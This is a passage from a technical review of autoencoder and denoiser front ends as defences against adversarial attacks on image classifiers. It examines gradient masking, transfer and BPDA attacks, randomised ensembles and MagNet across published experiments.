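| MNIST, FGSM, 80/255 | 69.96% | 72.95% | 32.03% | 73.94% |
| MNIST, PGD, 20/255 | 96.52% | 97.19% | 88.20% | 95.60% |
| MNIST, PGD, 80/255 | 65.64% | 81.39% | 1.11% | 71.90% |
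| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 5/255 | 62.07% | 69.49% | 49.62% | 61.63% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 10/255 | 47.47% | 57.03% | 28.34% | 44.36% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 5/255 | 62.07% | 69.49% | 42.80% | 66.33% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 10/255 | 28.56% | 49.45% | 18.28% | 44.91% |

For the substitutes of a different design, the FGSM and PGD figures on CIFAR-10 at 5/255 match to two decimal places, both with and without the autoencoder. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce such a match, so one row is probably a copying error, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

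Every white-box attack on Kim and colleagues' autoencoder system did more damage than the matching transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 10/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.55% using the system's own gradients, but only to 44.91% using those of the same-architecture substitute. Against the structure-to-signal autoencoder of Folz and colleagues, transfer attacks did more damage than white-box attacks. Kim and colleagues' autoencoder clearly doesn't mask gradients to that degree. But they didn't run the attack that exposed the weakness of Folz and colleagues' defence, which takes its gradients from the backbone in use. That attack could still lower the system's 71.24% accuracy on MNIST.

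The autoencoder raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 18.28% to 44.91% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 and from 1.11% to 71.90% on MNIST at 80/255. Kim and colleagues also conclude from these results that it is robust to black-box attacks. But white-box PGD found adversarial examples for nearly all of the same images within the same limits, so at least 44% of the CIFAR-10 test images have an adversarial example that the transfer attack didn't find. The higher accuracy means that perturbations made against one trained autoencoder and backbone transfer poorly to another.

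Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) found in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* that a small change to the autoencoder can stop many adversarial examples from working. They trained bottleneck autoencoders so that a fixed classifier would make the same predictions on the reconstruction as on the original image. White-box attacks through the autoencoder cut accuracy to almost 0% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers then replaced the autoencoder with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy on the same adversarial images rose to 67.59% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 73.87% for SLIDE, an attack that limits the sum of the pixel changes. Vacanti and Van Looveren suggest combining checkpoints to strengthen the defence with little extra work. But an attacker can include all the checkpoints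 when searching for adversarial images, much as Carlini and Wagner did with 32 autoencoders against MagNet.

### Combination with masking defences

Kim and colleagues reasoned that if the autoencoder only masked gradients, it would add little to a defence that already masks them. They trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with two such defences. One divides the raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. The other, guided complement entropy, is a training loss that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Kim and colleagues classify this loss as gradient masking partly because black-box attacks defeated it in their own tests.

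Adding the autoencoder raised accuracy over either defence alone, under both white-box and transfer attacks. This is weak evidence that the autoencoder adds robustness, because two sources of masking can add up. The temperature and the training loss act on the classifier's scores, while an autoencoder changes the direction of the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. An autoencoder that scrambled that direction would also raise white-box accuracy on top of either defence. The gain under transfer attacks is harder to explain by masking, but as with the transfer results above, the perturbations may not carry over.

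### The size of the gradient

A defence can also mask gradients by shrinking them, so Kim and colleagues computed

G = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁

over the N test images, where f is the composite model up to and including its final probabilities. They don't specify which output they differentiated. It cannot be the sum of the ten probabilities, because that is always 1 and has no gradient.

On CIFAR-10, G rose from 5.9 × 10⁻³ to 6.9 × 10⁻³ with the autoencoder, which is evidence against gradient shrinkage. On MNIST, according to the text of *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, the autoencoder made the gradient smaller, but the printed values rise almost fivefold, from 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻³. The PDF and the web version have the same values, so the error is probably in the manuscript. The larger CIFAR-10 value is in bold, as is the MNIST value of 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. If bold always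 marks the larger of the two values, one MNIST exponent is a misprint and the gradient fell by about half.

Kim and colleagues concede that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box accuracy on MNIST. As support, they compare two results in which LeNet5 alone scored about 70%. Adding the autoencoder raised accuracy to about 89% in the white-box attack, but only to about 73% in the transfer attack. However, the perturbation limit was 20/255 in the white-box attack and 80/255 in the transfer attack, which also used a substitute model with a different architecture. With a same-architecture substitute, the autoencoder's gain at 80/255 was 42 points under FGSM and 71 under PGD, compared with 19 in the white-box result. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the smaller gradients contributed. Halving a gradient wouldn't change an FGSM or PGD step anyway, since both attacks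 use only its sign.

### "Not masked" and "robust" are separate claims

Let A be a system's accuracy under the white-box attack and R its true robust accuracy, so that R ≤ A. The system doesn't mask its gradients if A − R is small, or at least if useless gradients don't explain the difference. It is robust if R is large. A system that doesn't mask its gradients may still not be robust, and an ordinary undefended classifier is an example.

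On CIFAR-10 at 10/255, A is 0.55%, so A − R is at most 0.55 points. Masking can therefore hide adversarial examples for at most 0.55% of images, and no transfer test is needed to rule out more. R is also at most 0.55%, so the system isn't robust at this limit. The front end roughly doubled the score at 5/255 and nearly tripled it at 10/255, but each gain was less than three percentage points.

On MNIST at 20/255, A is 71.24%, so R could be anywhere from 0% to 71.24%. The transfer results of 95.60% and 97.19% are weaker upper bounds than A, so they don't narrow this range, though they make it unlikely that the system's own gradients are worse than a substitute's. The autoencoder's ordinary differentiable layers don't rule out masking either, because Boytsov and colleagues found remarkably strong masking in a fully differentiable, convolutional front end. The 41-point improvement over LeNet5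 is only a difference between two upper bounds. Kim and colleagues could have reduced the uncertainty with a query attack or BPDA, but they ran neither. Their case against masking is therefore incomplete on MNIST, where the robustness might be real, although it is conclusive on CIFAR-10, where the robustness is negligible.

### The robust-feature hypothesis

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for the gain other than masking. They start from the idea that classifiers use some features that survive small perturbations and others that predict the label well but break easily, and they suggest that an autoencoder relies on the robust kind to reconstruct images. This fits an earlier report, in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), that autoencoders are much harder to attack than classifiers. But an attack on an autoencoder has to change its reconstruction visibly, while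 an attack on a composite model only has to change it in a way that the backbone is sensitive to.

To test the hypothesis, Kim and colleagues changed the design. They placed a classification layer directly on the encoder's output and trained it together with the autoencoder on MNIST, using the loss

L = L_ce + λ · L_rec,

where L_ce is the classification loss and L_rec the squared reconstruction error. With λ = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier. In a second version, each training step reduced L_ce once and then L_rec γ times.

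| Attack and limit | Classification only | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 20/255 | 63.73% | 69.07% | 72.48% | 69.02% | 70.26% |
| FGSM, 50/255 | 9.3% | 11.96% | 13.52% | 13.60% | 14.67% |
| PGD, 20/255 | 28.78% | 36.53% | 39.86% | 40.40% | 49.51% |
| PGD, 50/255 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.51% | 0.37% | 4.89% |

More weight on reconstruction meant higher accuracy under attack in every row, up to λ = 4 and γ = 2. Beyond those values accuracy generally fell, which Kim and colleagues attribute to training that put too little emphasis on classification. The steady rise fits the hypothesis and makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the network in this test is not a front end. The decoder plays no part in classifying an image, and the encoder is trained with labels. In the main experiment, the autoencoder was trained without labels and the backbone classified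 the reconstructed images. Kim and colleagues also ran no masking checks on the new design, so the same doubt about gradient masking applies to these gains.

The benefit may come from training on a second task rather than from reconstruction in particular. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, found that models trained on several tasks at once resist attacks on a single task better. Reconstruction is a second task in the joint network. Kim and colleagues didn't include a control with a different second task, which would show whether reconstruction helps more than other tasks do.

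Their explanation for why the features are robust is also open to doubt. They assume that adversarial perturbations exploit information about the class, and that an autoencoder trained without labels is less sensitive to it. Vacanti and Van Looveren draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the absence of labels. They argue that an autoencoder trained only to reproduce pixels may also reproduce the perturbation, because nothing in its training reflects the attacker's goal. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves that good reconstruction isn't sufficient for robustness by constructing a case in which an autoencoder reconstructs clean images perfectly and adversarial ones almost perfectly, yet the classifier behind it has poor robustness. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

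Finally, Kim and colleagues compared the autoencoder with PGD training. They reasoned that if both produce robustness through the same features, adding the autoencoder to PGD training should help little. On MNIST, the autoencoder's benefit was smaller when the backbone had PGD training but still significant, which only partly fits the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder reduced the PGD-trained backbone's accuracy under attack. Kim and colleagues take this drop as a hint of a shared cause, but it could equally mean that the reconstruction loses detail the backbone needs. Masking could also produce a gain like the one on MNIST, since Boytsov and colleagues found that adversarial training of the backbone can make a gradient-masking front end even more resistant to gradient attacks.

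### The same arrangement with a different training loss

Kim and colleagues presented their work at an IEEE image-processing conference in October 2020. Their university's repository lists three citations in Web of Science, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct reply. The closest comparison is *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, by Li, Tian and colleagues (2019). They also put a small convolutional autoencoder in front of a fixed MNIST classifier and attacked the whole system, but they trained the autoencoder to minimise the classifier's loss on PGD examples computed afresh against the composite model.

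Li and colleagues set the weight of the reconstruction loss to zero when they trained their autoencoder on MNIST. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.3 was 94.8%, so reconstruction can't account for the result. In the same test, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, which was trained on examples generated from the backbone alone, scored 1.3%. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues trained on reconstruction scored 2.45% at a limit of 80/255. Li and colleagues' autoencoder also kept much of its effect in front of classifiers it had not trained with. PGD accuracy was between 88.2% and 90.9% for three other convolutional networks and 71.8% for a network without convolutions.

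On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a network with skip connections and kept a reconstruction term in the loss. Accuracy under PGD was 43.6%, close to the 48.2% they got by adversarially training the classifier itself, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 63.5%. The scores may be too high, since they come from single training runs, 1,000 test images and the same PGD settings in training and testing. On MNIST, accuracy was 82.7% under a Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on the perturbation. By the criterion of Athalye and colleagues, this means that at least this attack wasn't working properly.

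## The case that front ends mask gradients

A front end can raise accuracy under a white-box attack without removing any perturbation, if its derivatives send the attack in the wrong direction. The structure-to-signal autoencoder of Folz and colleagues does this, but the small autoencoder that Kim and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 doesn't to any important degree. More surprisingly, an ordinary denoiser kept a classifier's accuracy at 88% under PGD although almost every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

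### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. They found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking they call obfuscated gradients.

Gradients shatter when a front end contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. If a front end rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, its output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. Yet the rounding removes little of an adversarial perturbation. The levels are 0.067 apart, so adding 8/255 (0.031) to every pixel pushes about 47% of evenly spread values over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.067. The average change after rounding is still 0.031. Defenders have used JPEG compression and reduced bit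 depth as front ends, and both involve rounding.

Thermometer encoding shatters gradients too. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. BPDA cut the accuracy of a model with this encoding to 30%, which Athalye and colleagues found was worse than not using the encoding. Designers can also shatter gradients unintentionally, through numerical instability.

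Stochastic gradients come from front ends that make random choices at test time, such as how to crop the image, which pixels to drop and fill in, or what noise to add before the encoder. Attackers use EOT against these front ends.

Gradients vanish or explode when a front end performs a long chain of computations, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 20 steps, a gradient that halves at each step shrinks to about a millionth of its size, and one that grows by half at each step increases more than 3,000-fold. Defense-GAN, which cleans an image by a repeated search, has such a chain. Athalye and colleagues get around it with a change of variables, writing the image as x = q(z), where q is a differentiable function whose outputs the front end f leaves unchanged, so that f(q(z)) = q(z). The attacker can then search over z without differentiating the chain.

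A plain autoencoder can have a mild form of the same problem. Many decoders end in a sigmoid, which keeps each output p between 0 and 1. Its derivative is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 for a nearly white pixel with p = 0.999. A uniformly smaller gradient doesn't hinder FGSM or PGD. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, so its derivative becomes zero and that pixel contributes nothing to the gradient.

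Each of these causes is visible in the design of the front end or in the size of its gradients. However, Boytsov and colleagues found that a smooth, deterministic network with gradients of normal size can still mask gradients. Folz and colleagues had argued that their own network was safe from masking because it had these properties.

### A denoiser that resists gradient attacks

Their front end is DnCNN, a standard network for removing random noise from photographs. It is a stack of convolution layers without a bottleneck. A skip connection adds the input x to the stack's correction r(x), so the network computes f(x) = x + r(x). DnCNN also has batch normalisation. Designers normally use both features to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding during training.

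Boytsov and colleagues placed DnCNN before a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the front end on PGD examples computed against the whole system. They adapted the procedure from Norouzzadeh and colleagues, but dropped the additional losses that rewarded denoising and trained for only about one epoch (one pass through the training data), at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Adversarial training of a whole classifier on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens of epochs.

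The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and for a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of classifier, on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 random test images and the ImageNet figures from 200. The ± values are 99% confidence intervals, which are undefined when an attack succeeds on every image.

| Attack | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 with front end | ViT alone | ViT with front end |
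|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 ± 3% | 91 ± 3% | 83 ± 7% | 82 ± 8% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 0% | 88 ± 4% | 0% | 79 ± 8% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75 ± 5% | – | 48 ± 9% |
| Square | 1 ± 0% | 1 ± 1% | 18 ± 8% | 21 ± 8% |
| finite-difference PGD, 10 steps | 3 ± 2% | 5 ± 2% | 60 ± 9% | 62 ± 9% |
| BPDA, 10 steps, 5 starts | – | 0% | – | 0% |

Under PGD alone, the front end appeared to make an undefended classifier almost perfectly robust without reducing its clean accuracy. BPDA then broke the defended classifier completely, using a fifth as many steps as PGD. The front end also made practically no difference to robustness against the two query attacks, which never use its derivatives. If it were removing perturbations, robustness to those attacks should have risen too.

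The query attacks are less informative on ImageNet. Finite-difference PGD left the transformer at 62% accuracy with the front end and 60% without it, even though ordinary PGD showed that the bare transformer's true robust accuracy is zero. To save queries, Boytsov and colleagues changed ImageNet pixels in groups of five 8 × 8 squares, so all 320 pixels in a group got the same estimated gradient. Such a coarse estimate probably misses much of the detail that an effective perturbation needs.

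Boytsov and colleagues used an even simpler version of BPDA than the usual one, taking the backbone's gradient at x instead of f(x) because this front end hardly changes an image. An attacker who didn't know about the front end would follow the same gradients. The reverse happened with Liao and colleagues' denoiser, where the transfer attack from the backbone mostly failed but PGD through the whole system succeeded.

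The recipe worked in all 14 combinations of backbone and dataset, including those with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The systems scored 65% to 96% under standard PGD and at most 3% under BPDA. Boytsov and colleagues found only one earlier report of a fully differentiable convolutional network that became more resistant to PGD through a special training procedure. That network was trained with differential privacy, a technique for protecting the training data, and the effect appeared only on MNIST and at low accuracy.

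Li and colleagues' autoencoder, which was also trained on PGD examples, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 26 points, while the lightly trained DnCNN did not measurably lower it. A front end that affects neither clean accuracy nor the success of query attacks probably changes very little about how the system labels images, within the perturbation limit or outside it.

### The evidence for masking

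Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons for attributing the high scores to gradient masking.

The first piece of evidence is how accuracy changes with the perturbation limit, ε. For adversarially trained classifiers without a front end, accuracy under attack fell quickly as ε grew. With the front end it fell much more slowly and was still above zero at ε = 1. At that limit an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the attack must have failed to find errors that were certain to exist.

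They also point to the black-box attacks, which did more damage than the gradient attacks. A black-box attacker has less information, so this shouldn't happen when gradients are useful. As a check, they ran standard PGD and black-box, finite-difference PGD on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images against adversarially trained classifiers without a front end. Standard PGD cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 65% to 42%, while finite-difference PGD cut it only to 53%. Standard PGD also did more damage to the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

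Third, attacks that bypass the front end succeeded. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows directly that adversarial examples existed for nearly all the images on which PGD had failed. A badly configured attack could also explain the other two findings, but that is unlikely here because AutoAttack's separately designed gradient attacks failed on most of the same images. These include FAB, which its designers claimed copes with gradient masking.

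Numerical faults don't explain the failure either. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of a ResNet-152 during 50 steps of PGD on all three datasets, with and without the front end. No gradient value was infinite or undefined. In both cases, only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in absolute value, and 99% were below 2,000. The front end did make the distribution more uneven, with extreme values one or two orders of magnitude larger.

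This masking doesn't fit any of the three causes well. The front end has no rounding step, makes no random choices and doesn't shrink the gradient to zero. Automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative of the composite model, but it still gives PGD very poor directions.

### How a nearly unchanged image can have a useless gradient

A function can stay close to its input and still have a derivative very different from 1. Take a front end that acts on each pixel value separately:

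f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x).

It never moves a value by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Its derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 5 cos(500x),

which runs from −4 to 6. The derivative is negative wherever cos(500x) < −0.2, which is true at about 44% of points. At those points the gradient tells the attacker to darken a pixel that should become brighter, or the reverse.

At x = 0.8, for example, the slope is −1.63 and f(x) is 0.791. An attacker who wants the backbone to receive a brighter pixel would follow the slope and reduce x by 8/255, which lowers the output to 0.777. Raising x by the same amount would increase it to 0.840.

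If the backbone is linear, the best direction for each pixel never changes. FGSM still moves only 56% of the pixels the right way and the rest the wrong way, and on average achieves about 13% of the change it could have made. Taking more steps with PGD doesn't fix this. Once a pixel steps from a point with the right slope to one with the wrong slope, the next step takes it back, and with a fixed step size it then alternates between those two values. Random restarts don't fix it either, because thousands of pixels would all have to start at favorable values.

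The front end does not remove any of this danger. Raising a pixel by 8/255 raises the output by 0.031 on average, with a range of 0.011 to 0.051 depending on the pixel's starting value. An attacker who treats f as the identity replaces the misleading slope with 1, so they always move in the right direction and get the full effect of the perturbation.

The same reasoning applies to any front end of the form f(x) = x + r(x), such as DnCNN. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of r, and even a small correction r can have large derivatives if it changes rapidly with x. The sine function is only an illustration, and Boytsov and colleagues have not established that their denoiser oscillates like one. The extreme gradient values they measured are compatible with oscillation, but other irregular functions would produce them too.

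The training objective may explain why such a front end arises. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples that PGD finds, which it can do by making the system robust or by changing the derivatives so that PGD finds weaker examples. Changing the derivatives may need only small adjustments to a network that starts near the identity, which would fit the tiny learning rate and the unchanged clean accuracy. Testing this conjecture would require tracking the front end's derivatives during training.

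### Randomised ensembles of front ends

On CIFAR-10, the complete AutoAttack package would still have exposed these single models because it includes Square. Boytsov and colleagues then removed that safeguard by training three composite models and having the system pick one at random for every prediction and every gradient computation.

Choosing a model at random for each query disrupts query attacks. Square keeps a change if the loss improves, but the loss may now improve only because the second query reached a different model. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18 classifiers without front ends scored 76 ± 5% under Square with random choice, while one of them alone scored 1%. They had no defence against gradient attacks, and standard PGD reduced their accuracy to 2 ± 2%. With front ends, the three models scored 89 ± 4% under PGD and 74 ± 5% under Square, but BPDA still cut their accuracy to 3 ±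 2%.

The combination works because front ends mask the gradients and random selection disrupts attacks that rely on queries. AutoAttack's setting for randomised models uses only gradient attacks, with EOT to average over the random choices. Averaging several misleading gradients needn't produce a useful one. Even when Boytsov and colleagues added Square to this setting, an ensemble of three vision transformers kept 74 ± 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, had 71.1% at the time. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and AutoAttack's warning about randomness is easy to miss. A model can also be random by accident, if its user forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network.

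Adversarially training the backbone made the overstatement larger. In the next table, the first column gives the perturbation limit for the PGD examples used to train each backbone. The attacks used ε = 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The middle columns are cumulative, so the Square column counts only images that also survived the gradient attacks. For the last column, the researchers computed adversarial examples on the backbone alone and then tested the whole system on them.

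| Training limit | System | No attack | Gradient attacks | Square added | Transfer from backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | one model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 15.2 ± 3.2% |
| 2/255 | ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | one model | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4 ± 4.4% | 32.6 ± 4.1% |
| 4/255 | ensemble | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | one model | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8 ± 4.3% | 43.6 ± 4.4% |
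| 8/255 | ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

The ensemble trained at 2/255 scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under the transfer attack. It ranked first of the three ensembles under AutoAttack, and the one trained at 8/255 ranked last. The transfer attack reversed that order, so someone choosing a defence by its AutoAttack score would have picked the least robust ensemble.

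The accuracy that remains under the transfer attack rises with the backbone's training limit, so it probably comes from the backbone. It is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

AutoAttack does work against some randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles without front ends from three adversarially trained classifiers with different designs. At a training limit of 2/255, the individual models averaged 30% accuracy under PGD. The ensemble kept 64% under standard PGD, so the variety of models made that attack less effective, but AutoAttack with EOT reduced accuracy to 29%. Averaging gradients is therefore enough when the individual gradients are good, and the extreme scores in the table depend on the masking.

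### Random choice as a practical defence

Boytsov and colleagues did not set out to propose a practical defence, but they end the final version of their paper, published in 2025, by discussing whether randomised ensembling can serve as one. Their own ensembles are poor candidates because adaptive attacks reduced those with ordinary backbones to near-zero accuracy.

There is a theoretical argument for random choice. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) cites a game-theoretic result by Pinot and colleagues that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. For K models chosen with equal probability, the expected accuracy on an image x with label y is

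min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/K) · (number of models that label x + δ as y).

The attacker has to choose δ before knowing which model will run, so choosing the model at random helps only on images for which no single perturbation fools every model.

This formula limits what an ensemble of weak models can achieve. If a perturbed image fools one of three models, the ensemble misclassifies it at least a third of the time. BPDA fooled a single vision transformer with a front end on practically every CIFAR-10 image, so an ensemble containing such a model can have a true robust accuracy of at most about 67%. This shows, without running BPDA on the ensemble, that the 74% under AutoAttack was too high. The 15.2% bound for the single model trained at 2/255 similarly limits an ensemble that contains it to about 72%, well below 90.8%.

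An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly has a further advantage. If a perturbation fools one model in three and each submission draws a new model, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is about 98%. Expected accuracy is therefore most relevant when an attacker gets only one attempt.

Experiments on randomised ensembles without front ends have also been discouraging. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that these ensembles are less robust than the usual PGD-based attacks suggest, and presents an adaptive attack that succeeds against them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* notes that existing ensembles were more vulnerable than their designers claimed, and derives the conditions under which random selection is useful. Heredia et al. (2025) developed another attack on randomised mixtures of classifiers in *Lattice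 Climber Attack*. Random selection may still add some robustness when the ensemble's members are themselves robust and fail on different perturbations, but the members with front ends failed on largely the same ones.

### How far the result carries over to bottleneck autoencoders

The denoiser result shows that a front end, including an autoencoder, can mask gradients even if it has convolution layers, is differentiable and has normal-sized gradients. The attack that exposed the masking is harder to apply to autoencoders, because it depends on the front end being close to the identity function.

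Suppose a front end changes no image within the limit by more than η per pixel. Suppose also that the backbone mislabels an image z within the limit, along with every image within η of z. The front end's output f(z) is one of those images, so the backbone mislabels it too, and z fools the composite model. A front end with a very small η can therefore protect an image only if its adversarial examples all lie close to the edge of a wrongly labelled region. If the front end appears to protect nearly all images, the attack must be following misleading gradients. The structure-to-signal autoencoder, which reproduced images almost exactly, seems to be a similar case.

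A bottleneck autoencoder may reproduce clean images well but change perturbed ones a lot, so η can be large for some images within the limit. Accuracy could then rise because the network actually removes perturbations. The identity is also a poor approximation to the derivative of a network with a narrow bottleneck.

BPDA with the identity can therefore refute a claim of robustness for such an autoencoder, but it can't do much to support one. Any adversarial examples it finds are real, but if it finds none, the autoencoder may have removed the perturbation or the attacker may have used the wrong derivative. A better version would train a second, smoother network to imitate the autoencoder on both clean and perturbed images, and differentiate that network instead. A query attack doesn't need a substitute for the autoencoder.

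How the front end was trained may matter as much as its architecture. Kim and colleagues trained their autoencoder only to reconstruct images, and PGD worked well against it on CIFAR-10. Boytsov and colleagues trained theirs against PGD, so training favored front ends that make PGD fail. Li and colleagues used the same kind of objective for their MNIST autoencoder, so its high score under PGD could partly come from masking, and its resistance to an unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack makes that more likely. The DnCNN experiments can't show how much of the score comes from masking, because an MNIST autoencoder can discard far more of an image than a near-identity denoiser does.

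## The case that the attacks left the front end out

Misleading gradients can only stop an attacker who uses them. In many studies of autoencoder defences, the researchers computed adversarial examples on the backbone alone, passed the finished images through the autoencoder and measured accuracy. A front end can score well in that test even if it isn't robust and doesn't mask gradients. Leaving the front end out of the attack can't explain the results of Kim and colleagues, who differentiated through their autoencoder, but it explains the scores of several better-known defences. A 2014 paper on autoencoder cleaning had already described the problem.

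### The first stacked network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained a bottleneck autoencoder on MNIST that compressed each image's 784 pixels to 128 numbers. It learned to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. Four classifiers misread almost every adversarial digit made against them, but only 2% to 3% once the autoencoder had processed the digits first. An autoencoder trained on one classifier's adversarial digits also worked on those made against the other three, which then misread at most 9.2%.

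They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. The attack succeeded again, and it needed smaller changes to the input than an attack on the classifier alone.

| Classifier | Error after cleaning | Mean distortion, classifier alone | Mean distortion, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
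| autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The printed formula defines distortion as the mean squared pixel change. A mean square of 0.084 would make the perturbation nearly as large as the digit, so the values are probably root mean squares. Either way, the autoencoder made all four classifiers easier to attack. The convolutional network suffered most, with the distortion needed to fool it falling by 60%.

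In the two-pixel example, the front end could only delete directions, so it could never bring the decision boundary closer to an image it left unchanged. A trained autoencoder can also stretch directions. To first order, the distance to the boundary is the backbone's score margin divided by the length of J_f(x)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of that margin. Training on a fixed set of perturbations teaches the network to cancel those, but the loss does not penalize amplifying others. Gu and Rigazio give a similar explanation: the autoencoder has more "blind spots" with respect to the classification task because it learned without knowledge of that task.

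An autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise cleaned almost as well in the best cases, with errors of about 5% to 12%. The paper reports that stacking made it more vulnerable too. The paper's remedy was to drop the front end and train the classifier with a penalty on its layers' derivatives. This modestly raised the distortion, to between 0.102 and 0.107.

### MagNet's detectors and reformers

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published three years later, has two stages. Detectors reject images that look unnatural, and an autoencoder called the reformer cleans the rest before classification.

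One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ and rejects the image if the error is too large. The other compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x), on the reasoning that the autoencoder should hardly change the label of a natural image. It softens both sets of probabilities first, because otherwise they are often too close to 0 and 1 to show a difference. Meng and Chen set the thresholds on clean images so that each MNIST detector rejects at most 0.1% of them.

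The autoencoders compress very little. On MNIST, the narrowest layer holds 588 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the network has three convolution layers without pooling, and its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image. The CIFAR-10 network is effectively a small denoiser, so the argument that a narrow bottleneck has no room to encode a perturbation hardly applies.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but did not account for MagNet. Meng and Chen call this a black-box attack; this report calls it oblivious. MagNet correctly classified or rejected more than 99% of adversarial digits for nine attacks out of ten, and between 76% and 100% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Because rejecting an adversarial image counted as a success, MagNet could reach 100% against FGSM on CIFAR-10 even though it classified only 86.8% of clean images correctly.

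When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through MagNet's reformer, every adversarial example fooled it. They argued that nobody knew how to build a classifier without adversarial examples, and that a defender should instead make them hard to find. Borrowing the idea of a secret key from cryptography, they proposed that MagNet hold many autoencoders and pick one at random. An attacker who couldn't predict the choice would have to fool them all.

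To test this, they trained eight autoencoders together on CIFAR-10, with a loss term that rewarded different outputs. They removed the detectors, which the standard attack couldn't handle, and computed adversarial examples against one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was practically 0% when the system used that autoencoder, and 90% to 94% when it used any other. When the system chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%.

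The 81% is what one would expect if the attack fools only one of the eight autoencoders, since seven eighths of 92.7% is 81.1%. The test did not include an attempt to fool all eight, which the defence was supposed to make hard. The attack also ran at its lowest confidence setting, so it stopped as soon as the wrong label scored highest. The resulting examples lie right at one system's decision boundary and have little chance of crossing another's.

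### Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner did try to fool many autoencoders at once. With their 32 substitutes, they searched for an image x′ with target label t that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max(max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −1) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

Rⱼ is the j-th reformer, Dⱼ is the j-th detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. The first sum keeps falling until the target label's score is at least 1 higher than any other label's on every reformer's output. This margin helps the example transfer to unseen reformers. The second sum is zero once the image passes all the detectors. Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds on their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's detectors too. They chose c and d by binary search and ran each attack for 10,000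 steps.

The attack succeeded on almost every image without access to the defender's weights, which undermines the comparison with cryptography. Autoencoders trained on the same images for the same purpose evidently share most of their weaknesses, whereas a message encrypted under one key doesn't help an attacker work out another key.

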